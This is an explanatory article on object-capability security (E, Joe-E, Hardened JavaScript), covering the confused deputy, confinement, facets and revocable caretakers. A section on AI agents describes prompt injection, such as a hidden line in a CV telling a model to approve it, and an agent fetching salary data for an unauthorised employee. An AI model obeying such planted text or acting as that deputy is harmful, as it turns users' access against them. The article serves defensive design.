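# Object-capability languages: attenuation, membranes and confinement in E, Caja and secure JavaScript, and their use for AI agents

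## What an object capability is and what problem it solves

An object capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and gives the power to use it. In an object-capability language, a program can affect something only if it holds such a reference. E, Joe-E and Hardened JavaScript are languages of this kind, and Caja was a system for running untrusted web code under the same rule. The idea began in operating-system research in the 1960s and moved into programming languages in the 1970s. People who build AI agents have recently begun using it too.

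### Code that runs with all its user's powers

Most software runs with more authority than it needs. *Robust Composition* (Miller 2006), the dissertation that sets out the language E, uses the card game Solitaire as an example. Solitaire needs only some processor time and memory, a window to draw in, the player's clicks, and one file for the score. On the desktop systems of the day, it ran with all of the user's authority, so it could delete any of the user's files, search their email for something to sell, or install a back door. The game is probably not malicious, but an attacker who exploits a bug in it gets the same powers.

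The usual remedy is a sandbox, with a list of permitted actions fixed before the program starts. Miller objects that nobody knows the right list in advance, because what a program needs changes as it runs. Solitaire, for example, needs the score file only once the player has picked one. A sandbox around a whole application also doesn't restrict the parts inside it individually. Mettler, Wagner and Close point out in *Joe-E* that the Java standard library lets any Java code write to any file the Java runtime can reach. An image viewer that loads a plug-in for a new picture format therefore lets the plug-in write to any of those files, although a bad decoder should be able to do nothing worse than produce a wrong picture.

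Under the principle of least authority, each component should get only the authority its task needs. That includes enough to do the job, so following the principle doesn't require giving up features for safety. The component should get the access each request needs when the request is made.

The obstacle is ambient authority, the power that code has because of where it runs or whom it runs as, without having been handed a reference. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, defines it as authority that its user exercises but does not select, and compares it to a building whose doors have no keys and open by themselves for people deemed worthy. For example, a Unix program opens a file by calling `open()` with a file name and no credential, and the call succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under.

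### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Besides giving code more power than it needs, ambient authority makes it hard for honest code to use its power for the right purpose. *The Confused Deputy* gives the standard example, a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Hardy, who wrote the paper, describes the story as nearly true.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's colleagues had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in that directory too. A user came across that name and supplied it as the destination for debugging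 output. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system let it write over (SYSX)BILL, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes, and none of them works well. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but people have good reasons to send output there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might be entitled to write there. It could refuse only BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler for each new one. Tymshare eventually added a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it meant to use. However, some applications soon needed more than two, and files were not the only things that needed protecting. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s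 and "or"s.

The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its license, and no way to specify which one a particular write relied on. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, and the term is still used. It means a program with authority of its own that is led to use it on behalf of someone who lacks it.

Capabilities prevent this problem. Whoever installs the compiler gives it a reference to the statistics file, and the user passes it a reference to the output file. The compiler writes statistics through the first and debugging output through the second, without looking up a file name or checking permissions. A user who has no reference to the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

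### Why a name and a right should travel together

Two everyday Unix commands show the same difference on a small scale. Miller compares these ways of copying a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

In the `cp` line, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) passes `cp` two file names as text, "foo.txt" and "bar.txt". `cp` must open the files itself, so it needs to be able to open any file the user might name. The least authority it can work with is therefore access to the user's whole file system. In the `cat` line, the shell opens the two files first and passes `cat` the open files, which Unix calls file descriptors. `cat` needs only the right to read the first file and write to the second.

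Unix runs both commands with all of the user's authority, so `cat` is currently no safer than `cp`. They differ in how much of that authority each could lose and still work. This depends on whether the caller passes file names, as with `cp`, or open files, as with `cat`, which few people would think of as a security decision. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* argues that existing systems already contain the better `cat` style, and that an object-capability system differs from them mostly by removing the `cp` style. Function calls in ordinary programming languages work like `cat` because the caller works out what its own variable names refer to and passes the objects.

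Miller, Yee and Shapiro dispute a view often found in textbooks, that capabilities are just another way of storing access control lists, which record who may use each file. In that view, both hold the same information as a table with programs down the side and files along the top, where each column is a file's access list and each row is a program's capabilities. Their first main objection is that the table is a snapshot and leaves out the rules by which entries change. Their second is that an access list points from the file to its users, so a program must refer to the file by a separate name, and the Tymshare user exploited this separation between name and permission. They also observe that access lists deal in coarse units such as user accounts, while capability systems distinguish every running instance of a program. The argument from names seems stronger than the one about coarse units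 because it follows from the direction of the pointers, whereas they concede that coarse units are only how people have built such systems in practice.

Miller and colleagues claim only that capabilities prevent one common kind of confusion, in which an outsider designates a resource that the outsider may not use. Removing ambient authority is not enough on its own to prevent it. A program that holds a ring of keys, receives the name of a door from a stranger, and tries every key until one turns is as easy to misuse as the compiler was. Joining the name to the right to use it prevents this, because a stranger who cannot open the door cannot designate it either. However, a program that holds two references can still use the wrong one by mistake.

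### The basic terms

In Miller's model, an object consists of code and state, and the state consists of references to other objects. Objects act on one another only by sending messages along references. A message can carry other references as arguments, which is how access spreads. A capability is a reference to anything other than plain data. The number 7 is not a capability, because anyone who can work out that 7 is the number needed already has it.

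Mettler and colleagues give the example of a Joe-E `Log` object whose only public method, `write`, appends a line of text. A reference to that object is a capability to append to the log. The holder cannot erase or alter earlier entries, because the object has no method for doing so, and code without the reference cannot access the log at all. A reviewer can verify this by reading the dozen lines that define `Log`, without checking the rest of the program.

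### Permission and authority

When objects can act for one another, a program's permissions are distinct from its authority. Permission is the right to invoke an object directly, which a program has by holding a reference to it. Authority is every effect the program can cause, whether directly or through other programs that act for it.

In Miller's illustration, Alice and Bob are objects. Alice has permission to write to `/etc/passwd`, the Unix file that lists user accounts. Bob doesn't, but Bob can send messages to Alice, and Alice's code copies the text of Bob's messages into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, even though a list of who holds permission on it would not include Bob.

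Suppose someone wants to be certain that Bob can never put arbitrary text in that file. Checking current permissions is easy but not enough, because it misses what Alice relays for Bob. Knowing Bob's actual eventual authority would be enough, but that depends on everything every program might do, which nobody can compute in general. Analysts therefore use bounds, which are sets that certainly contain the true answer and may contain more. Miller classifies them by what they bound and how much they take into account.

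| | What will actually come about | Bound from the reference graph and the behaviour of some programs | Bound from the reference graph alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | EP: intractable | BP: takes analysis | TP: easy |
| Authority | EA: intractable | BA: takes analysis | TA: easy |

Each set in a row is contained in the one to its right, so EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA, and each set in the upper row is contained in the one below it. Anything absent from BA or TA is therefore absent from EA, so an analyst can rule it out. Absence from the bounds on permission in the upper row is not enough to rule Bob out, because he may still do the damage through Alice.

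Of the two usable bounds on authority, TA assumes that every program is hostile. Because there is a path from Bob to Alice to the file, the answer under TA is "maybe". It would still be "maybe" if a programmer changed Alice's code to accept only a new password for Bob's own account, even though the policy would then hold. BA distinguishes the two cases because it takes into account what Alice's code does. Much real access control consists of small programs like the revised Alice, which hold access to something powerful and let others use only part of it. A bound on authority must therefore include the behaviour of such intermediaries, or it cannot distinguish careful designs from careless ones. Miller argues that this omission lies behind several published "proofs" that capability systems cannot enforce basic policies, such as revoking access.

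To use BA, somebody must read Alice's code and be right about what it does. Miller also restricts the whole analysis to overt effects, those that pass through messages, so it doesn't cover leaks through timing or shared hardware.

The distinction between permission and authority also explains the term "least authority". Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder used the older term "least privilege" in 1975, and Miller finds it unclear whether they meant permission or authority. A program with permission to call only one object can still have enormous authority if that object carries out any request.

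### From 1965 to Hardened JavaScript

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT described the first version in 1965. Their operating system gives each computation a list of capabilities and lets it use only what is on that list. Hardy later helped build KeyKOS, an operating system based entirely on capabilities. By 1973 several researchers had noticed that references between objects in a programming language could serve as capabilities, and Carl Hewitt's Actors model, which drew on early Smalltalk, made such references the only way for one part of a program to affect another. Miller traces E from there through a language called Joule and then an extended subset of Java, now known as Original-E, that the company Electric Communities used to build a shared virtual world. Joe-E was also based on Java, but it was designed to remove as little as possible so that programmers could keep using a language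 they already knew. According to *Joe-E*, an entry in the programming-language database PLDB, the language influenced Caja, a subset of JavaScript. Hardened JavaScript followed, and applies the same approach to modern JavaScript by freezing the built-in objects that all code shares.

### Why agent designers have taken this up

An agent is a language model in a program that lets it act by calling tools, which are functions such as reading a file or sending an email. The ordinary program around the model, called the harness, holds the real access, such as passwords and network connections, and carries out the model's tool calls. In a prompt injection, text in something the agent reads leads it to follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who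 hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

AI agents can have a problem much like Tymshare's. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, describes a client program connected to a file system, a database, an email account and a command shell. The model can use all four at any time, so a sentence planted in an email can set off a shell command. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example with no outside attacker, in which an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary and the agent, which does have access, fetches it. Several proposals from 2026 explicitly use capabilities to address this problem, including *AgentCap* and *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them*.

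Semgrep says capabilities leave "no confused deputies", a stronger claim than Miller and colleagues made, and the difference matters for agents. Hardy's fix depends on the compiler's code keeping two references for two purposes. A programmer writes that code once, and a reviewer can check it. In an agent, the model chooses at every step which tool to use and for what purpose, and the text it has just read can influence that choice. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and advises designers to plan for the worst that an attacker with direct access to the tools could do. In Miller's terms, that worst case is TA, the bound that doesn't rely on good behaviour, and the way to reduce it is to give the model fewer capabilities. The harness, by contrast, is ordinary code, so a reviewer can read it as they would Alice's and take into account what it withholds.

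## How a language makes references unforgeable

Hardy's fix for the Tymshare compiler works only if users can't get a reference to the billing file by some other route. An object-capability language has to close every such route, so its designers need to know all the ways an object can come to hold a reference, of which Miller lists four.

### Four ways to get a reference

Suppose an object, Bob, holds a reference to another object, Carol. There are four ways this could have come about:

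1. Initial conditions: Bob already held the reference when the analysis began.
2. Parenthood: Bob created Carol. At that moment, no other object refers to Carol.
3. Endowment: a third object, Alice, already referred to Carol, created Bob, and put the reference into Bob's starting state.
4. Introduction: Alice already referred to both Bob and Carol, and sent Bob a message with Carol as an argument.

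Assignment is not on the list because it only lets Bob drop references or move them between its own variables. Returning a result does not add a fifth way, because Miller treats a call as two messages. The caller creates a small object to receive the answer and passes it with the request, and the other side replies by sending that object a message.

Take four objects. Alice holds references to Bob and Carol, Carol holds one to Dave, and Bob and Dave hold none. Alice then sends Bob the message `bob.foo(carol)`. Following the references from each object gives this:

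| Starting from | Reachable before the message | Reachable after it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob, Carol, and Dave through Carol | the same |
| Bob | nobody | Carol, and Dave through Carol |
| Carol | Dave | the same |
| Dave | nobody | nobody |

Bob now has permission to invoke Carol. Whether Bob also has authority over Dave depends on what Carol's code does with Bob's messages. Bob does not get a lasting reference to Alice, because references are one-way.

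Before Alice sent anything, an analyst who trusts none of the four objects would have had to allow for all this and more. Even Dave might end up with a reference to Bob, because Alice could pass one to Carol, who could pass it to Dave. The bound from the reference graph alone is therefore very loose within a connected group, but it is much more useful for objects in separate groups.

Suppose Carol holds no reference to Dave, so Dave is unconnected to the other three. Creating an object can't change that, because a new object starts out connected to its creator and holds only references its creator supplied. An introduction that gives Bob a reference to Carol can't change it either, because Alice was already connected to both, so all three were already in one group. No step ever adds a reference between two unconnected groups, so Dave stays unconnected however long the program runs. Miller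 sums this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Garbage collectors, which free memory that a program no longer uses, depend on the same reasoning. Once running code can't reach an object, it never will again, so deleting the object is safe.

Most real programs are not split so cleanly, but often two groups of objects are connected only by one or two objects that hold references into both. Everything that passes between the groups goes through those objects, so a reviewer can concentrate on them.

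### What the language has to take away

The argument fails if there is a fifth way to get a reference. As Miller puts it, what an object program can do depends on the abilities its language provides, while its security also depends on the language's inabilities. Ordinary object languages follow the four rules most of the time, but they also contain features that go around them:

- Casting integers to pointers. C++ lets code turn a number into a pointer, so Bob could guess Carol's address in memory.
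- Reading private state. If Bob's code can look inside Alice, it can take the reference to Carol without any introduction.
- Mutable global variables. Two objects with no connection can use a shared variable as a drop box and leave references there for each other.
- Powerful globals, such as a library function that opens any file by name. These are where ambient authority comes from.
- Reflection, which lets a program inspect and operate on its own parts. Java's version can switch off the protection on private fields, so a holder of the append-only `Log` object could pull out the text buffer inside it and rewrite old entries.

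Miller and Shapiro note that avoiding such things is good object programming practice even where security doesn't matter. But a programmer who merely avoids them has no protection from other people's code that uses them.

### Objects from closures in E

E has none of these features to remove, because Miller and his collaborators built its objects out of closures. A closure is a function together with the variables that were in scope where the program defined it. E adds message dispatch, so that one object can answer several kinds of request, and variables that can change. This is a shortened version of Miller's counter example:

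```
def makeTally() {
    var count := 0
    def up   { to incr() { return count += 1 } }
    def down { to decr() { return count -= 1 } }
    return [up, down]
}
```

Each call to `makeTally` creates a new variable, `count`, and two objects that use it. Code that holds only `up` can raise the count, but if it sends `decr` to `up`, it gets an error because `up` has no such method. Ordinary variable scope restricts direct access to `count`. Code outside `makeTally` can't touch the variable directly, because it is out of scope there and E has no operation for looking inside an object.

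The shared variable also follows the four rules. In E, every assignable variable is an object, called a Slot, with one message for reading its value and another for setting it. `makeTally` gets a reference to the Slot by creating it (parenthood), then creates `up` and `down` with that reference (endowment). Addition is also a message, since `a + b` is shorthand for `a.add(b)`. A reviewer of E code therefore has only one kind of interaction to consider, which is sending messages.

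Private state can still go wrong if another object's code runs partway through a method, for example after the method has checked a balance but before it has subtracted from it. To prevent this, E gives each group of objects, called a vat, a single thread and a queue of messages. The vat finishes all the work set off by one message before it takes the next, and code inside a vat can't start threads. The language has to enforce this rule, because a hostile client could ignore a convention, start a thread and call in at a bad moment. If a method calls another object, that object may still call back before the method has finished. For such cases, E also lets the method queue a message for later instead of making an immediate call.

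### Joe-E: the same rules inside Java

Joe-E's designers made it by removing the parts of Java that break object-capability rules. Every Joe-E program is therefore still a Java program, which the standard Java compiler and runtime handle unchanged. A separate checker, which Mettler and colleagues call the verifier, reads the source code one file at a time and rejects anything outside the subset, but never rewrites a program.

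Java already rules out pointer arithmetic. Native methods, which are written in another language such as C, would bring it back, so Joe-E code can't define them. Static fields, Java's form of global variable, may hold only data that can never change, including everything the data points to. The programmer marks a class `Immutable` to declare that it meets this standard. The verifier then checks that no field of the class can be reassigned and that every field has an immutable type. It doesn't check whether unmarked classes would qualify, because the designers wanted programmers to be able to predict its results.

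With this check, the image viewer's author can require every untrusted decoder to be `Immutable`, to accept only an array of bytes, and to return only arrays of bytes. Such a decoder can't keep any data from one picture to the next, and nobody can pass it a capability by mistake. A reviewer can learn this from the interface without reading the decoder's code.

The Java standard library was harder to deal with. Joe-E's designers had to go through it method by method and decide what to allow, a process known as taming. They removed the constructor that turns any file name into a `File` object. They also removed `getParentFile()`, because code with access to one file could call it repeatedly and reach the root of the file system. Another constructor opens a named file inside a given directory, but if the directory argument is null, Java treats the name as a full path and opens any file. Joe-E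 hides that constructor and supplies a replacement that first checks for null.

Some leaks are harder to spot. Suppose Alice calls Bob, and Bob passes a private capability to a helper, Chuck. If Chuck throws an exception containing the capability and Bob doesn't catch it, the exception reaches Alice, which can extract the capability. Nothing in Bob's code shows that this could happen. Joe-E therefore requires exceptions to be immutable, so they can't carry capabilities.

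Java's `finalize()` method, which runs when the garbage collector is about to discard an object, can also give an attacker an object whose constructor failed. Mettler and colleagues describe a class, `OddInt`, whose constructor throws an exception if it is given an even number. An attacker writes a subclass with its own `finalize()` method and passes zero to the constructor, which throws the exception. When the garbage collector runs `finalize()` on the half-built object, the method saves a reference to it. The attacker now has an `OddInt` that contains zero, so code can no longer rely on an `OddInt` being odd. Joe-E forbids programmers from defining their own `finalize()` methods.

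Mettler and colleagues acknowledge that taming is the weakest part of this design. People have to decide by hand which methods to permit across a huge library, and a single wrongly permitted method can undo the rest of the design's protections. E has the same problem with the Java methods it exposes. A security review of DarpaBrowser, a web browser built in E, found that E's list of safe methods included several methods that broke the rules.

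### What people have built with Joe-E

Joe-E is meant to make programs easy to check for security. *Language and Framework Support for Reviewably-Secure Software Systems*, a Berkeley dissertation on the language, calls a system reviewably secure if an experienced programmer with the source code can easily verify its security. Published case studies show what this checking involves.

The largest is Waterken, a server that hosts web applications whose owners don't trust one another. It has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of Java. After each event, Waterken must save either every change an application has made or none of them. If it saved only half of a payment, a user could create money from nothing. To find the changes, the server goes through all the objects that the application could reach during the event. This works because Joe-E prevents the application from changing a global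 variable or hiding a reference somewhere the server doesn't look, both of which are possible in plain Java.

The same restrictions make caching safe. Joe-E code has no access to clocks, random numbers or other sources of unpredictable results, so the same code on the same state always gives the same answer. Waterken labels each response with a hash of the application's code and the state that code read. If the hash hasn't changed, the server can reuse the old response.

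Joe-E's designers also converted an HTML parser that was originally more than 10,000 lines of Java. The converted parser's output depends only on its input. They report that Joe-E's restrictions caused no serious trouble in the programs they wrote. They expect other programmers to find this style of design harder because few know it, and suggest that an expert could divide a program into modules and have colleagues write the less sensitive ones.

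In *Fine-Grained Privilege Separation for Web Applications*, Krishnamurthy, Mettler and Wagner (2010) used the connectivity argument directly. They built a webmail service from eight servlets, which are Java objects that answer web requests. They set out to show that an attacker without Alice's password could neither read nor change her mail, even if the attacker was working with the servlets' programmers.

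In their framework, servlets are immutable, so each user's state lives in a separate session object. A new session holds an `Auth` capability, which returns a user's mailbox in exchange for the right password and then disables itself, so one session can open at most one mailbox. The reviewers compared the objects reachable from Alice's session with those reachable from an attacker's. The two sets had only three classes in common, which create accounts, check passwords and send mail. The reviewers read those classes closely. They also had to check that no servlet acting for Alice altered her mail in response to something another session could influence through those classes, such as which account names exist.

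With this approach, the server handled about 20% fewer requests than an ordinary Java version on a page listing the subjects of 1,000 messages, and each session took about two kilobytes more memory. The framework had no support for databases, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues had not found a good way to divide up access to one. They also had not tried the framework on a large application.

These studies show that Joe-E can support real programs of up to about 17,000 lines, and that reviewers can settle important questions about a whole program by reading small parts of it. They are weaker evidence that Joe-E saves reviewers' time, because the language's own designers took part in the reviews and did not compare review times with those for the same programs in ordinary Java.

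### Loading new code

So far, every new object has run code that was already part of the program. A plug-in arrives later, from somebody else. To bring it in, an object-capability system uses a loader, which takes the new code and an explicit set of named references, and returns a new object:

```
def plugin := loader.load(pluginCode, ["picture" => picture,

"log" => log])
```

In the plug-in's code, the name `picture` means the picture object and `log` means the log. Miller calls the necessary guarantee loader isolation. The caller must receive the only reference to the new object, and the supplied set must contain every reference the object starts with. These are the rules of parenthood and endowment, applied to code from outside. Someone who loads a plug-in without reading its code can deny it network access by leaving the network out of the set.

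Miller's test of whether a loader meets this standard is to compare it with a slow loader that a programmer could write in E itself. The slow loader is an interpreter that works through the new code step by step and looks up each name in the supplied set, so the objects it makes can't do anything that the set doesn't permit. A fast, built-in loader hands the code to a compiler or to the hardware instead, and it meets the standard only if its objects can't do anything that the interpreted ones couldn't.

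Loaders usually fail this test because of what Miller calls magic names, which work inside the loaded code even though nobody supplied them. E's loader accepts a few, such as `true`, `false` and `throw`. Miller admits this breaks the model and should be fixed, but considers it mostly harmless because those names give no authority. Unix has more serious ones, including the `open()` call. In KeyKOS, by contrast, a program could use system calls only to invoke capabilities it already held.

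Java comes close to being an object-capability language. Its programmers can write their own class loaders, which decide what most imported names refer to, but they can't replace certain system classes, some of which give authority. According to Miller's dissertation, this is why Java is not an object-capability language. Mutable static variables would not disqualify it on their own, because one could treat each class as an object and its static variables as that object's private state. The problem arises when code can reach a class that nobody chose to give it. Later work on modules includes *Controlling Module Authority Using Programming Language Design* (2020), which combines a capability-based module system, which controls what resources a module can access, with an effect system, which controls how the module uses them.

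### Confinement

Loader isolation lets a person run a program they don't trust on data they want to keep secret. The computer scientist Butler Lampson described this challenge, known as the confinement problem, in 1973. Miller explains the solution by analogy with a pocket calculator from the days before wireless, where wires correspond to references in an object-capability system. The calculator's buyer might doubt its arithmetic but could safely enter financial figures, because no wire could carry them back to the manufacturer.

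Suppose Max has written a calculator program and wants to keep its code private, while Cassie wants to use it without leaking her figures. Both rely on the same E system, which provides a function called `makeFactory`.

1. Max passes the code to `makeFactory` and gets back a factory, an object that contains the code and no capabilities.
2. Max sends the factory to Cassie. Her program accepts it only if it carries a mark that `makeFactory` alone can apply, so Max can't substitute an object of another kind.
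3. Cassie asks the factory for a calculator and supplies a set of references. The factory passes the code and the set to the loader.

The resulting calculator runs Max's code but has only the references Cassie gives it. If she gives it none, it can only return results to her. Two calculators from the same factory can't communicate unless she connects them. Max is also protected, because Cassie can't read the code inside the factory.

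Confinement applies to objects at their creation, so Max could not have achieved this by sending Cassie a calculator that was already running. She would have had no way to tell what references it held or to take them away.

It also depends on the introduction rule's requirement that Alice hold references to both Bob and Carol. Many access control systems let the creator of a file grant access to anyone. Under such a rule, Max could create a mailbox and grant Cassie's calculator access to it. Under Miller's rules, Max would first need a reference to the calculator, and the loader gave the only one to Cassie. Miller names Cal-TSS, an experimental operating system, as one of the early designs that lacked this requirement, and says that capabilities without it can't solve Lampson's problem.

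Cassie can also connect confined programs so that information flows only one way. In 1984, Earl Boebert argued that capability systems could not enforce a standard military rule, under which a program cleared for secret material may send information to one cleared for top secret, but not the reverse. He reasoned that if the lower program could send anything up, it could send a capability, which the higher program could use to send information back down. Several later papers repeated the claim. Miller and Shapiro answer it with a few lines of E. Cassie creates a variable that accepts only integers, gives the lower program a function that sets it, and gives the higher program a function that reads it. Integers can go up, nothing can come down, and capabilities can't pass in either direction. As with Alice and the password file, someone has to read the two functions to confirm this.

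### What the model leaves out

Miller's analysis covers only effects that travel by message, so it solves only part of Lampson's problem, which included any way a program might leak its customer's data. For example, a confined calculator could run quickly for some figures and slowly for others, and somebody watching the machine could work out the figures from the delays. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also exclude such leaks from their claim about the privacy of mail. Joe-E helps a little, since code without a clock can't measure delays, but an observer outside the program still can.

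The model also doesn't stop a program from using up memory or processor time. In E, ordinary operations allocate memory, and all the objects in a vat share it, so any of them can exhaust it. Any of them can also loop forever and keep the rest from running. Miller therefore aims for a weaker guarantee, defensive consistency, which means that an object never gives a wrong answer to a client that behaves properly, whatever its other clients do, although it may give no answer at all. Miller argues that this is often enough, because an attacker usually gains more by corrupting a program than by stopping it, and people notice when a program stops. Joe-E likewise sets no limit on computation, so a bad image decoder can hang the viewer, although it can't read the user's files.

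An attacker could corrupt an object by using up nearly all the stack, the memory that keeps track of nested calls, and then calling the object so that it fails halfway through an update. If the attacker's code could continue after that failure, it could exploit the half-updated object. Joe-E therefore forbids code to catch errors of this kind. It also forbids Java's `finally` blocks, because they run even after such an error.

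Every guarantee depends on the platform, which includes the verifier, compiler, runtime and hardware. Joe-E's designers wrote more than 300 tests for their verifier and libraries, but a bug there could still let forbidden code through. Ordinary Java code in the same program can break any of the rules, so it is part of the platform too. Somebody therefore has to review Waterken's 4,000 lines of Java as carefully as they would without Joe-E. Max and Cassie both have to trust the same loader. If they use separate machines and neither trusts the other's, cryptography can protect the references that pass between them, but Cassie can't use it to verify that a program on Max's machine is confined.

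## Attenuation: handing on less than one holds

A reference lets its holder call every method of the object it points to, for as long as the holder keeps the reference. Miller calls such access "unconditional, full, and perpetual", which is often more than the recipient needs. To attenuate that access, a programmer writes a second object that holds the first and does only part of what the first can do, and gives the recipient a reference to the second object instead. The second object is ordinary code, so any component that holds a capability can attenuate it for another component without an administrator or a special language feature. Miller and Shapiro treat even read-only access to a file as full access to a different object that supports only queries.

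### A log with two facets

Van Cutsem, in *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps*, works through an example in which two modules, Alice and Bob, share a log. Alice should only write to it and Bob should only read from it. Both modules come from outside packages, and the application's author trusts neither. A first attempt might look like this:

```
class Log {
  constructor() { this.entries = []; }
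  write(entry) { this.entries.push(entry); }
  read() { return this.entries; }
}
const log = new Log();
alice.setup(log);
bob.setup(log);
```

Bob has the whole log here, so Bob can call `log.write`. Bob could also replace the log's methods or tamper with the arrays built into JavaScript. Hardened JavaScript prevents both by freezing objects, which is what `harden` does in the next version:

```
function makeLog() {
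  const entries = [];
  const size = () => entries.length;
  const write = (entry) => { entries.push(entry); };
  const read = () => [...entries];
  const writer = { write, size };
  const reader = { read, size };
  return harden({ writer, reader });
}
const { writer, reader } = makeLog();
alice.setup(writer);
bob.setup(reader);
```

The variable `entries` is local to `makeLog`, so only the three functions inside can use it. `writer` and `reader` are facets, objects that share the same state but each offer only some of the operations on it. The `up` and `down` objects in E's counter and the two functions in Cassie's one-way channel were also facets.

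Van Cutsem first tries a simpler approach, passing Alice the bare `write` function and Bob the bare `read` function. If both modules later need to know the log's size as well, the application's author has to change every call that sets up a module. With facets, the log's author adds `size` in one place. The log's author also decides once how to divide the operations, whereas with the `Log` class everyone who uses a log has to remember to restrict it.

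Facets also leave a reviewer with less code to check. Mettler and colleagues describe an application that must log every network request. A reviewer can read the component that receives requests to check that it logs them all, then rule out other entries by checking that no other component can get a reference to the log. If the log has facets, the reviewer can skip components that hold only `reader` in the second check.

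### Why read() returns a copy

In the first version, `read` returns the array in which the log keeps its messages. Bob can use that array to change the log:

```
log.read().length = 0;
log.read().push("forged entry");
```

The first line erases every message, because JavaScript deletes an array's contents when its length is set to zero. The second adds a message without calling `write`. Facets alone would not prevent this, because if `reader.read` returned the original array, Bob could change it directly using the array's own methods and properties. `reader.read` therefore returns a copy, `[...entries]`, which Bob can change without affecting the log. Van Cutsem suggests an immutable data structure as more efficient, since it would avoid copying the log at every call.

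There is still a gap, because the copy is a new list of the same entries. If an entry is an object, Bob's list and the log both refer to that object, and Bob may be able to alter it. Alice could also write the `writer` facet itself into the log as an entry. Bob would find it there and could then write. Accepting only text fixes both problems:

```
const write = (entry) => {
  if (typeof entry !== "string") throw TypeError("text only");
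  entries.push(entry);
};
```

JavaScript strings are immutable and can't contain references. Cassie's channel accepted only integers because they have the same properties. Without this check, keeping Bob restricted to reading depends on Alice not giving her facet away.

### Narrowing an object from outside

Only the log's author can write its facets, since they need access to the private variable. Anyone else who holds `reader` can narrow it with a filtering forwarder, a wrapper that passes on some messages and blocks or changes others. Suppose Bob uses a helper that needs only the ten latest entries:

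```
const recent = harden({
  read: () => reader.read().slice(-10)
});
```

Bob gives the helper `recent` and keeps `reader`. The log's author doesn't have to agree to this or even know about it. The revised Alice in the password example, who accepted only a new password for Bob's own account, was also a filtering forwarder. Miller points out that a Unix programmer can get the same effect with a process that reads requests from a socket and uses its own permissions to carry out the acceptable ones.

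A bug in the forwarder `recent` can at worst give the helper everything `reader` offers, because `recent` has no other authority to pass on. Miller contrasts this with systems that allow new access rules only inside the platform, where a faulty rule puts every program at risk.

### Switching access off

A caretaker is a wrapper that forwards messages to one object until its owner switches it off. To give Bob temporary access to the log, the application's author can put one in front of `reader`:

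```
function makeRevocableReader(target) {
  const caretaker = {
    read() { return target.read(); },
    size() { return target.size(); }
  };
  function revoke() { target = null; }
  return harden([caretaker, revoke]);
}
const [bobReader, revokeBob] = makeRevocableReader(reader);
bob.setup(bobReader);
```

Bob's calls work as before until the author calls `revokeBob()`. After that, `target` no longer refers to the log's reader, so every call Bob makes produces an error. `harden` doesn't prevent this, because it freezes objects but leaves the local variable `target` assignable. Alice has a separate facet and can still write.

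Revocation can't take back information, so Bob keeps any text he has already read. Revocation also depends on `read` returning a copy. If `read` had returned the original array, Bob could have saved it and kept reading and changing the log after the author called `revokeBob()`.

This caretaker works only for objects with `read` and `size` methods, but Miller's `makeCaretaker`, written in E, works for any object. It slightly simplifies a pattern that David Redell described in 1974. The names change roles in this example, where Alice holds a reference to Carol and wants to give Bob access that she can withdraw. The numbers on the right are comments added for the explanation below.

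```
def makeCaretaker(target) {              # 1
    var enabled := true                  # 2
    def caretaker {                      # 3
        match [verb, args] {             # 4
            if (enabled) {               # 5
                E.call(target, verb, args)   # 6
            } else {
                throw("disabled")        # 7
            }
        }
    }
    def gate {                           # 8
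        to enable() { enabled := true }
        to disable() { enabled := false }
    }
    return [caretaker, gate]             # 9
}
```

1. Alice calls the function with the object she wants to protect, so `target` refers to Carol.
2. Each call creates a new variable, `enabled`, which serves as the switch. The two objects defined below it share this variable.
3. The first object is the caretaker, which Alice will give to Bob. It has no named methods.
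4. In E, a `match` clause receives any message that no named method handles, which here means every message. If Bob sends `add(3)`, `verb` is the text "add" and `args` is a list containing 3.
5. The caretaker checks the switch each time a message arrives.
6. If the switch is on, `E.call` sends Carol the same message with the same arguments, and Carol's answer goes back to Bob.
7. If the switch is off, Bob gets an error.
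8. The second object is the gate, which Alice keeps. Its two methods turn the switch on and off.
9. The function returns both objects to Alice.

Alice then uses them as follows:

```
def [carol2, carol2Gate] := makeCaretaker(carol)
bob.foo(carol2)
carol2Gate.disable()
```

Bob can use `carol2` as if it were Carol until the last line runs. If Bob has passed `carol2` to another object, Ted, that line cuts off Ted as well, because, as Miller and colleagues note, Bob never had anything else to pass on. Alice can restore access with `carol2Gate.enable()`. In the earlier version by Miller and Shapiro, as in the JavaScript version, the caretaker drops its reference to Carol, so revocation is permanent. Permanent revocation is safer if someone untrustworthy might later get hold of the gate.

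Because `carol2` forwards every message, Bob can use it to call any powerful method that Carol's programmer adds later, without Alice deciding to allow it. The JavaScript caretaker for the log would not pass on a new method until somebody added it to the wrapper.

Caretakers made by different people also work together. Miller and Shapiro return to Cassie's one-way channel and suppose that the lower program, Q, builds a gadget that might have bugs. Q puts a caretaker in front of the sending end of the channel and gives the gadget the caretaker. Q can then cut the gadget off, and Cassie's rule still holds because everything the gadget sends must go through her channel. Neither precaution has to be designed with the other in mind.

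### What the caretaker relies on

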